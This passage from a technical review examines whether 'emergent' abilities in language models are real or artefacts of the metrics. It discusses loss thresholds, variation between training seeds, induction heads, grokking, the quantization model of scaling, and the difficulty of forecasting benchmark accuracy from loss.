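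The rescoring of GPT-3's sums is more reliable, since token edit distance doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But edit distance also has a chance level. If each digit is a token, a model that has learned only to reply with four digits will get about one digit in ten right by luck, for an average distance of roughly 3.6. Any improvement up to that point comes from learning the format rather than learning to add.

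Du and colleagues make a related objection to Xia and colleagues, who measured the perplexity of the correct options in BIG-bench and found smooth improvement on almost every task. In Xia and colleagues' own data, the perplexities of right and wrong options fall together and separate only towards the end of training, much as Wei and colleagues had seen in LaMDA.

### The case that was left out

Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the two exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match on the final answer, after the model had written out its working. The mirage argument should apply best here, because the final answer depends on several steps, so the threshold on GSM8K could still be a product of the metric.

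The paper's own statistics hint that it is. Du and colleagues report two correlations between score and loss for each dataset. The rank correlation is −1 if every fall in loss comes with a rise in score, however small, while the linear correlation is −1 only if the points lie on a straight line.

| Dataset | Pattern on the plot | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Improves from the start | −0.996 | −0.994 |
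| WinoGrande | Improves from the start | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| MMLU | Flat, then rises | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Flat, then rises | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Flat, then rises | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | Flat, then rises | −0.948 | −0.829 |

Du and colleagues treat the weaker correlations on the last four datasets as confirmation of the threshold. The linear correlations do support it, because a flat stretch followed by a climb is not a straight line. But GSM8K's rank correlation is about as strong as WinoGrande's, and WinoGrande has no flat stretch. If the GSM8K scores before the threshold had been pure noise, their order would have been random and the rank correlation would probably have been weaker, as it is on the exams, which have the same checkpoints and a threshold in about the same place. So the models may have been solving slightly more word problems at each successive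 checkpoint before the threshold, with gains too small to see on the plot. Repeated sampling of the kind Hu and colleagues used, or the probability of a correct answer, could settle whether they were.

The result on the exams is harder to reconcile with the mirage argument. For multiple choice, that argument depends on the probability of the correct option rising gradually while the grade stays at zero. On MMLU and C-Eval, that probability stayed near chance until the threshold. Another continuous metric might still detect earlier progress, but its proponents would have to show that it can't improve through changes in confidence alone.

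A flat average can also hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in such tasks by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions rose, fell back, and then improved steadily. At first the two patterns offset each other. In an invented example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 36% on the easy half of a four-choice test and falls from 20% to 14% on the hard half, the average stays at 25%, the score expected from guessing. Wu and Lo offer this as a possible explanation of emergence. It also means that an average at chance doesn't prove that a model is guessing on every question.

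### Emergence redefined by loss

On the strength of their curves, Du and colleagues propose a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. If chance counts as 0, performance at loss L is

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f increases as the loss falls. To connect this with the older definition, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed amount of text,

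L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The loss threshold thus implies a size threshold, which would explain the cases from 2022. That size isn't fixed, because a model trained on more text reaches the same loss with fewer parameters.

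The definition is an improvement in that respect, but it doesn't specify how fast performance must rise. Nothing in the formula makes f jump at η, and in the data, according to the paper, performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. After the change of metric, then, the curve still has a flat stretch followed by a bend. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. This shape gives little support to sharpness, but it does support unpredictability, at least for anyone who has only the flat part of the curve.

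If accuracy climbs gradually as loss falls, the climb also requires a large increase in scale. For example, with an irreducible loss L∞ of 1.7 and a scaling exponent α of 0.3, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 5.5 times as many parameters. If MMLU accuracy climbed over that range in a family with models only at the two ends, the plot would show one model at chance and the next well above it. Gopher's MMLU scores show this pattern, and the two models differ in computation by a factor of 43.

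Read literally, the definition is also too broad. An untrained model that gives every token in a 65,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of about 11 and can do none of the twelve tasks. Every ability is therefore absent at some high loss and present at a lower one, including the eight that improved "from the start", meaning from the first checkpoint. Those eight may have had thresholds before that checkpoint. Wei's 2022 definition had the same problem with models of one or two parameters, and he allowed for a minimum size. A definition by loss would need a maximum loss, and the distinction between the two groups of tasks would depend on where researchers set it.

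A loss of 2.2 is meaningful only within this experiment. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the vocabulary divides the text. If a model's total loss on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 2,200, its average is 2.2. If another vocabulary divided the same passage into 1,200 tokens, a model that predicted it equally well would have an average of 1.83. Loss also depends on the mixture of texts, since some kinds of document are easier to predict than others. Du and colleagues extracted curves for LLaMA's largest model that show a loss of around 1.8 after only about a tenth of its training, but we can't tell from this whether it had passed the equivalent of 2.2. They acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

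Testing whether the four tasks share a threshold on another corpus would be more informative. Du and colleagues call the coincidence surprising and cannot explain why models should begin to succeed at law exams and everyday arithmetic problems at the same loss. It might be an accident of one corpus's particular mix of textbooks, code and web pages. Repeating the experiment would take a lot of computation, as training the 32-billion-parameter model alone took 20 days on 2,048 graphics processors.

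### A thousand models on a leaderboard

Berti and colleagues' survey cites a re-evaluation of two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, which found no typical sharp transition on twelve benchmarks. The 2022 paper had only a handful of models per family, so the re-evaluation seems to address the complaint about missing sizes.

The preprint on the first set, Sun, Wang and Søgaard's *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024), covers six of the benchmarks. Its data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a site where developers submit models for testing under uniform conditions. The models had between 10 million and 180 billion parameters, and the scores were ordinary benchmark scores such as accuracy. The study therefore tests whether the jumps remain under the usual metrics when many more models are plotted, not what happens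 under a continuous metric.

For each benchmark, Sun and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the number of parameters, adjusting for each model's architecture. They looked for a flat stretch at the start, which they took as a sign of a sudden ability, and concluded that there was none. The curves for GSM8K and WinoGrande were nearly straight. Three others rose and then wavered, and the curve for TruthfulQA fell, rose and fell again. But they also report that MMLU scores did not increase over the smallest fifth of the models, up to 1.31 billion parameters. This is a flat stretch at the start, and Du and colleagues also found one on MMLU.

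The straight line for GSM8K is also consistent with a late rise. A score that goes from 0.5% to 5% to 50% over two tenfold increases in size forms a straight line on two logarithmic axes, but most people would call it a jump if the score were plotted on an ordinary axis. This pattern would fit the hint in Du and colleagues' correlations that success on word problems grows from a very low level before anyone notices it.

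The method also tends to smooth out jumps. If ten model families each jumped from 25% to 65% on some test, the first at 1 billion parameters, the second at 2 billion, and so on up to 10 billion, their average score would rise by a steady 4 points per billion. Sun and colleagues' adjustment for architecture doesn't solve this, because it moves the curve for a given architecture up or down but not sideways. Many sizes are still missing. A fifth of the models have between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, and only about 2% have between 35 and 80 billion, so long stretches of the curve depend on few models.

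The models are also not independent of one another. About 63% are fine-tuned from existing models and 54% share the Llama architecture, so many are probably variants of the same few originals. Sun and colleagues found that the effect of size became hard to predict above about 7 billion parameters, which they see as partly consistent with the literature on emergence. A simpler explanation is that the curve is irregular there because it depends on who happened to submit large models and how they had trained them.

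Later work on the same leaderboard is more careful about this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) plots leaderboard scores against size but warns that the plots are observational. They reflect which models people submitted, how they trained them, and whether they targeted the benchmark, so they are not a controlled scaling law. In the leaderboard's second version, small models outdo large ones much more often on hard mathematics problems than on tests that require a lot of knowledge. A curve of score against size can therefore change shape because training methods improved for one kind of task.

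*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model family its own hidden variables to capture differences in architecture and training, and explains the scores of hundreds of models by a few underlying abilities. This removes much of the blurring that comes from fitting one curve to all families. But the method assumes that those abilities scale predictably, so a good fit isn't independent evidence that they do.

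Comparing models from different families can show that no single parameter count determines when an ability appears, but Wei and colleagues had already accepted this in 2022. Testing whether scores jump within a family requires models that share a corpus, a vocabulary and a design, with many checkpoints on both sides of the rise. The experiment by Du and colleagues meets those conditions, but they trained each model size only once, so their results can't separate the effect of loss from that of the random seed.

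## Jumps during training and differences between training runs

Nearly everyone who plots scores against scale, including Du and colleagues, trains each model size only once, because a second run of a large model costs as much as the first. But the random seed determines a run's starting weights and, in many set-ups, the order of its data, so another seed at the same size might have produced a very different score. A jump between two neighbouring sizes may therefore only mean that the smaller model's run was unlucky and the larger model's run was lucky.

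Discussions of emergence often run together three comparisons in which a sudden change can show up.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed | What a sudden change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over training time | Number of training steps | Size and seed | One run acquires the ability within a short stretch of training |
| Across sizes | Model size | Training data and method | Larger models have an ability that slightly smaller ones lack |
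| Between seeds | Random seed | Size, data and method | Some runs acquire the ability and others don't |

The 2022 claim was about model size, but the loss threshold that Du and colleagues reported came from checkpoints of three long training runs, so it is mainly evidence about training time. An ability could appear abruptly in every run that acquires it, while the share of runs that acquire it rises only gradually with model size.

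### Two hundred runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add, with 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that works on numbers longer than those in training. The models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, and markers in the prompts showed which digits line up. Each model's score was its exact match on 64,000 sums, so a shortage of test questions can't explain a score near zero.

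Zhao and colleagues separately varied the models' depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of attention heads per layer). Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At many sizes the 200 scores were bimodal, with one cluster of failed runs and one of successful runs. As the models grew, more runs succeeded, and the successful runs also became more accurate.

An invented example with ten runs at each of three sizes shows how this produces a jump.

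| Model size | Failed runs | Successful runs | Most common score | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 at 5% | 2 at 60% | 5% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium | 6 at 5% | 4 at 65% | 5% | 29% | 40% |
| Large | 4 at 5% | 6 at 70% | 70% | 44% | 60% |

The most common score stays at 5% and then jumps to 70% because successful runs begin to outnumber failed ones. The mean rises by 13 points and then by 15, while the success rate rises by 20 points each time.

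A researcher who trained only one model per size would in effect draw one run at random from each row, so the plot would depend on which runs were drawn. The chance of drawing two failures and then a success is 29%, and that plot would look like a textbook case of emergence at the large size. The chance of a jump at the medium size is 19%, of three failures 19%, and of three successes 5%. In the remaining 28% of cases, the score drops somewhere as the models get bigger.

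The real data on addition looked much like this. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got at least 20% of the sums right. The success rate and the mean score of successful runs rose gradually, even where the most common score jumped. The exception was between two and three layers, where both changed abruptly. With fewer than three layers, practically no run could handle the longer sums, but at three layers some runs did very well. When the researchers varied the width, the successful cluster appeared just as suddenly, at two heads per layer.

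Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. So the experiment has a threshold across sizes, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed, and someone with one run per size would probably place it too high. Depth also comes in whole layers, so going from two to three increases it by 50%, with no model in between to test.

In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, they also found that the mean score fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The dip came entirely from the success rate, since the mean of the successful runs kept rising. Wu and Lo had traced U-shaped curves to the mix of easy and hard questions in a test, but here the cause is the mix of failed and successful runs. A plot of one run per size couldn't distinguish the two causes.

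The paper's most striking figure also comes from the counting task. It shows a steep jump across model sizes for seed 93 and an almost straight line for seed 205. These are the most extreme of 250 seeds, and the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. The two curves show how much luck can matter, but because they were chosen for being extreme, they are weak evidence of how often it does.

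### Do the clusters survive a continuous metric?

Exact match could have created the two clusters by magnifying small differences in skill. On a 40-digit answer, a model with a 0.90 probability of getting each digit right would score about 1.5%, while one with a 0.99 probability would score 67%.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test sums:

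error = average over sums of (largest token loss in the answer)

This metric is continuous, because a small change in the model's probabilities can only change the largest loss by a small amount. They used the largest loss rather than the average because errors are rare and have little effect on an average. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to 39 of the 40 correct digits but only 0.01 to the other. It will almost never get the sum right, but its average loss is only 0.12, while its largest loss is 4.6.

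The addition runs still fell into clusters under this metric, so exact match wasn't the only cause of the clustering. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a visible bump. Comparing hundreds of runs of the same size tests the mirage argument better than rescoring a single curve.

The same check on a language model is less conclusive. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

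When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% on the test. At 10% they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. The models with 1.5 billion parameters already did so at 10%. The main text gives 80 runs for this size too, but the appendix lists only 20 seeds per mixture, apparently for the larger model.

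At 10%, the loss on the MMLU answers was also bimodal. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. They got p < 0.001, so a departure this large would be very unlikely if the losses came from a single-peaked distribution. In some other mixtures, the loss formed clusters that were not visible in the accuracy scores. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

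But the models in the low cluster scored below chance because they didn't answer in the required format, so the split separates runs that had learned to reply with a letter from runs that hadn't. A model that assigns little probability to any of the four letters will also have a high loss on the correct one, whatever it has learned about the subject. Du and colleagues' threshold was the point where scores start to rise above 25%, and this experiment doesn't show whether runs cluster there.

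The 80 runs were not independent either. They all started with the same weights below the last attention layer, taken from a model that could already answer MMLU questions. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a damaged model relearns an ability, which may differ from how reliably a model trained from scratch acquires it.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by training models from scratch, again with 80 seeds, to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In the question examples used for training, moving the first auxiliary verb always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules gave different results only on the test sentences. Scores for three-layer models clustered around 70%. Six-layer models mostly scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently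 applied the wrong rule.

The failed runs in this case had a different ability from the one the test measured. The result also limits the claim that the underlying change is gradual, because the mean score itself jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10%.

### When a run makes its jump

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, while Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

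In one of Baherwani and colleagues' four tasks, the model reads a string, then the same string again without its last token, and has to supply that token. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, but at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten did. When they learned it varied a lot between seeds, but was earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the correct token was very small until then, and rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Since a probability is a continuous metric, Baherwani and colleagues count this jump as evidence against the mirage argument.

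Their result suggests how the three comparisons are connected. Suppose each run acquires an ability suddenly, at a time that depends partly on luck, and larger models tend to acquire it sooner. When training stops, some of the small models have the ability and others don't, so their scores form two clusters. More of the large models have it, so the success rate rises with size. A plot with one run per size then shows a jump wherever a run without the ability is followed by a larger one with it.

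This may not explain all of Zhao and colleagues' clusters. They trained their addition models until performance on sums of the practised lengths had levelled off, so the failed runs hadn't been cut short in the usual sense.

To find out what changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it. Each attention head has a pattern, the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on each earlier token. The researchers copied these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time, leaving everything else unchanged. They then ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Copying the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the ability.

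The earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns and could already do most of the rest of the computation. In the copying task, two of the heads had at first attended almost equally to all tokens. Later, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. Neither head would have been enough alone, which gives a reason for the sudden improvement.

However, Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads that raised the probability on one example, then measured the recovery on that same example. Testing the heads on a different example would have been fairer. They did compare the lists of heads across examples of the copying task in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, two lists shared 6 of their 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but in one run they shared only 2.

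Each task was also a single example. They preferred this because different examples of the same task jumped at different steps, which made trends harder to measure. This matters for the dispute because an average over many such examples would rise more gradually. The jump they found is in one prediction, whereas the 2022 paper was about scores on whole tests.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can describe the change. After step 512, Pythia's developers saved a copy only every 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens), so a rise that took 500 steps would look instantaneous. Plotting probabilities can also make steady progress look late. If the log-odds of the correct token (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else) rise by 0.5 per checkpoint, the probability takes 9 checkpoints to go from 1% to about 48%, but only 2 more to reach 71%.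 A rise from near zero to near one within a single interval is faster than that, so the abruptness is probably real, but a plot of the log-odds would better show whether the model was already improving before the jump.

### Induction heads

The two heads in the copying task use a mechanism that researchers at Anthropic had already linked to a sudden change. One of them, the induction head, searches the text for an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It relies on the other head, in an earlier layer, to record which token came before each one.

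In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The metric for this, how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th, was continuous, and the change also appeared as a bump in the ordinary training loss. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the improvement. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

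This is a jump over training time. It isn't a jump across sizes, because it happened in small and large models alike.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, offer an explanation for why induction heads form suddenly. By holding parts of a network fixed during training, they identified three smaller circuits that have to interact before an induction head forms. If each circuit is of little use without the others, improving them won't affect predictions much until all three are nearly ready.

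Longer inputs make the search harder. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result on an artificial task in which each symbol depends on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. Their models learned the rule with rows of up to 256 symbols, but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right symbols, the models started improving almost at once, which suggests that the difficulty lay in finding where to look rather than in the computation itself.

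### Progress before the jump

A network can be changing even while its score stays flat. The clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks that researchers understand completely.

One example is the parity task that Boaz Barak drew on in his reply to the mirage argument. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), the network receives strings of, say, 50 random bits and must output whether the number of 1s in three particular positions is odd or even. The positions aren't given, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A model that uses only one or two of the right positions is correct half the time, no better than guessing.

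This is why the error stays near 50% for so long before its sudden drop. In a million trials of a small version, no run got lucky early, as some should have if training were a blind search for the right positions. The time a run needed depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. From the start, the gradient for the relevant positions differs slightly from the gradient for the others. Each step amplifies this difference a little, which explains why the weights change gradually before the error moves. For a simplified network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for almost all of the time before success, and that this share approaches 100% as the strings get longer (if at least three positions matter). The plateau isn't inevitable,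 since the error began to fall immediately in two of their wider networks.

Grokking is a different kind of delayed success, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how this happens in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%.

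The finished network adds by rotating. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles of a and b. It then gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main run. If c is the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, the five terms add up to 5. For c = 8 they partly cancel and add up to about −2 (if all five have equal weight). Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it.

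Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to build two progress measures, metrics that change steadily before a visible jump. Restricted loss, the network's loss when it keeps only the five frequencies, falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss, the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove those frequencies, rises as the network comes to depend on them. The two measures divide training into three phases.

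| Epochs | Phase | Loss on test pairs | What changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | The network stores the training pairs and doesn't use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | The rotation method develops and starts to replace the stored answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | The remains of the stored answers disappear |

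The network had thus learned the method well before the test score improved, but the memorised solution was still interfering with its answers. Weight decay, a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero, removed that solution because the rotation method works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

Loss on the test pairs and restricted loss are both continuous metrics, but test loss stayed flat before dropping, while restricted loss fell much earlier. Replacing an all-or-nothing metric with a continuous one therefore won't necessarily reveal hidden progress. The metric also has to track the right part of the network.

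To find that metric, Nanda and colleagues first had to identify the five frequencies in the finished network. They then went back to the earlier checkpoints. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, progress measures are usually found this way. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work even for one tiny network.

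It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. Grokking occurred with a small set of examples that the network saw thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, training and test loss still dropped sharply, but at the same time. Baherwani and colleagues treat that as a separate phenomenon, which they call abrupt learning. Their results still contain some hidden progress, since the earlier Pythia checkpoints could already use attention patterns that they hadn't yet formed themselves.

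### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If abilities arrive suddenly, a theory has to explain why the overall loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that one task makes up too little of the total loss to disturb the trend. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a theory that also predicts the shape of the loss curve.

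They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. Models learn the most frequently useful ones first, and the usefulness of the rest falls off as a power law. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum is

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

with α positive. If learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then after n quanta the loss still to be removed is roughly

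L(n) − L∞ ∝ n^−α

which is a power law too. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the familiar scaling law follows.

If α = 1, the first quantum applies to 61% of predictions and the hundredth to only 0.006%. If learning the hundredth lowers the model's loss on those predictions from 1 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.00006, which is too little to see on a plot.

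Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure from 500 parity tasks, the most common of which appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different points in training, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. When they varied the size of the network instead, each task had a rough size below which the network failed and above which it succeeded. These results were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influenced which tasks a network learned.

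So a smooth loss curve doesn't show whether particular abilities improve suddenly or smoothly, since both kinds of improvement can add up to a smooth curve. To find out, researchers have to split the loss of real language models into parts.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who grouped examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. The paper also warns that a jump on a task can't show whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones at about the same time.

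Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a jump beneath a smooth loss curve. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. In all five runs, the average length of the correct words it produced rose sharply around epochs 230 to 250, as part of an overall rise from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. They consider their measures continuous and therefore safe from the mirage argument, but they counted a word as correct only if the whole string appeared in the training text, which is exact match on short strings. Steady improvement on single letters would make longer words appear late in the same way. The study also used only one tiny corpus, so it adds little evidence.

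Michaud and colleagues ran the best test of their theory on ordinary text, measuring the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, as the theory implies when predicting the token depends on a single quantum, but for most it improved at several sizes. The losses also didn't form two clusters, which they would have if each token were either learned or not learned.

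Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many quanta, much as a person's height depends on many genes. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a sudden drop in loss counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, almost any falling curve fits the theory unless researchers can identify the quanta independently.

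## Whether smooth metrics make jumps predictable

A curve can look smooth once every model is plotted, even if nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models alone. Accounts of the mirage argument often treat smoothness and predictability as one property. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, describes loss and token probabilities as following a "smooth, predictable power law". But a sharp change can be predictable, since water boils abruptly at a known temperature. Du and colleagues' MMLU scores climbed gradually, but only after a long flat stretch that did not indicate where the climb would begin.

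Wei asked for evidence that a smoother surrogate metric could predict the metric people care about. Researchers have since tried to provide it in several ways.

### From scale to loss to accuracy

Researchers usually forecast accuracy in the two steps that Wei had proposed. They extrapolate the loss on the task (or the log-probability of the correct answer) to a larger model, then convert it into accuracy with a second curve fitted to the smaller models.

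The second curve is usually S-shaped, which makes the forecast fragile. Take an invented four-option test on which

accuracy = 25% + 70% / (1 + e^(40(L − 1.5)))

where L is the loss on the correct answers. Accuracy stays at 25% while the loss is well above 1.5, and levels off at 95% well below it. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at 10²² FLOP and really falls by 8% with each tenfold increase in computation, but the researchers' scaling law puts the fall at 10%.

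| Training FLOP | Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Actual loss | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.00 | 25% | 2.00 | 25% |
| 10²³ | 1.80 | 25% | 1.84 | 25% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.62 | 26% | 1.69 | 25% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.46 | 84% | 1.56 | 31% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.31 | 95% | 1.43 | 91% |

The forecast loss is never off by more than about 9%, but the jump takes five times as much computation as predicted. A very small measurement error could cause this. If the researchers drew their line through two models, at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, measuring the smaller model's loss as 2.22 instead of 2.17 would be enough to produce the wrong forecast. An error in the other direction would make the jump come earlier than forecast, which is worse for safety.

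Real scaling laws also include an irreducible loss. If the loss in the example levelled off at 1.52, accuracy would never pass 47%. This level is hard to estimate from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same law several times, using different samples of training runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, and extrapolating by one order of magnitude worked, but further out they diverged because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. They also compared two transformer designs. The one that did better at small sizes would also do better at large sizes if both had the same irreducible loss, but the other would eventually overtake it if each had its own.

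Even finding a usable law took a lot of work, because small models were very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers choose before a run. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and the law became accurate only with 256.

The second step, predicting accuracy from loss, has its own problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports two-step forecasts fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and checked on larger ones. Forecasts that fitted accuracy directly to training computation were consistently better. In one case, a two-step forecast with an S-shaped second step fitted the smaller models more closely than the direct curve did, but still predicted the larger ones poorly.

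Neither kind of forecast is much use when every available model scores at chance, because flat accuracy scores can't show when accuracy will start to rise or where the second curve bends. In the example, the models up to 10²² FLOP all score 25%, which fits a threshold of 1.3 as well as one of 1.5.

### What the wrong options do to a forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where forecasts of multiple-choice performance go wrong. The team included all three researchers behind the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

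The paper breaks the scoring of a question into stages. The model first gives the correct option a log-probability over its whole vocabulary, and taking the exponential converts this to a probability. Dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. Accuracy and the Brier score are both computed from all the options' shares. Here is an invented question with four options.

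| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose more. Someone who predicted the first two rows perfectly would still not know the last row.

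The researchers ran five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the score at each stage tracked training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability didn't change that share, because the conversion preserves the order of the models. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options reduced the share to 40%. It stayed at about 40% with the Brier score and fell further with accuracy. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

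Averaging over a whole test doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so the shifts don't cancel as random errors would. A forecaster might do better by predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, which gives some encouragement for this approach. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether the approach could work.

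This result limits the conclusions that the mirage paper can support. In 2023, rescoring LaMDA with the Brier score made the jumps disappear. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are "insufficient for recovering predictability". The two findings are consistent only if a score can change smoothly without being predictable.

The 2024 study used correlations to measure how regularly scores rise across existing models, but it didn't test any forecasts. Scores that rise slowly for a long time and then sharply have a perfect rank correlation with computation, but the sharp rise would still surprise anyone who had seen only the early scores.

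### Forecasting from rare successes

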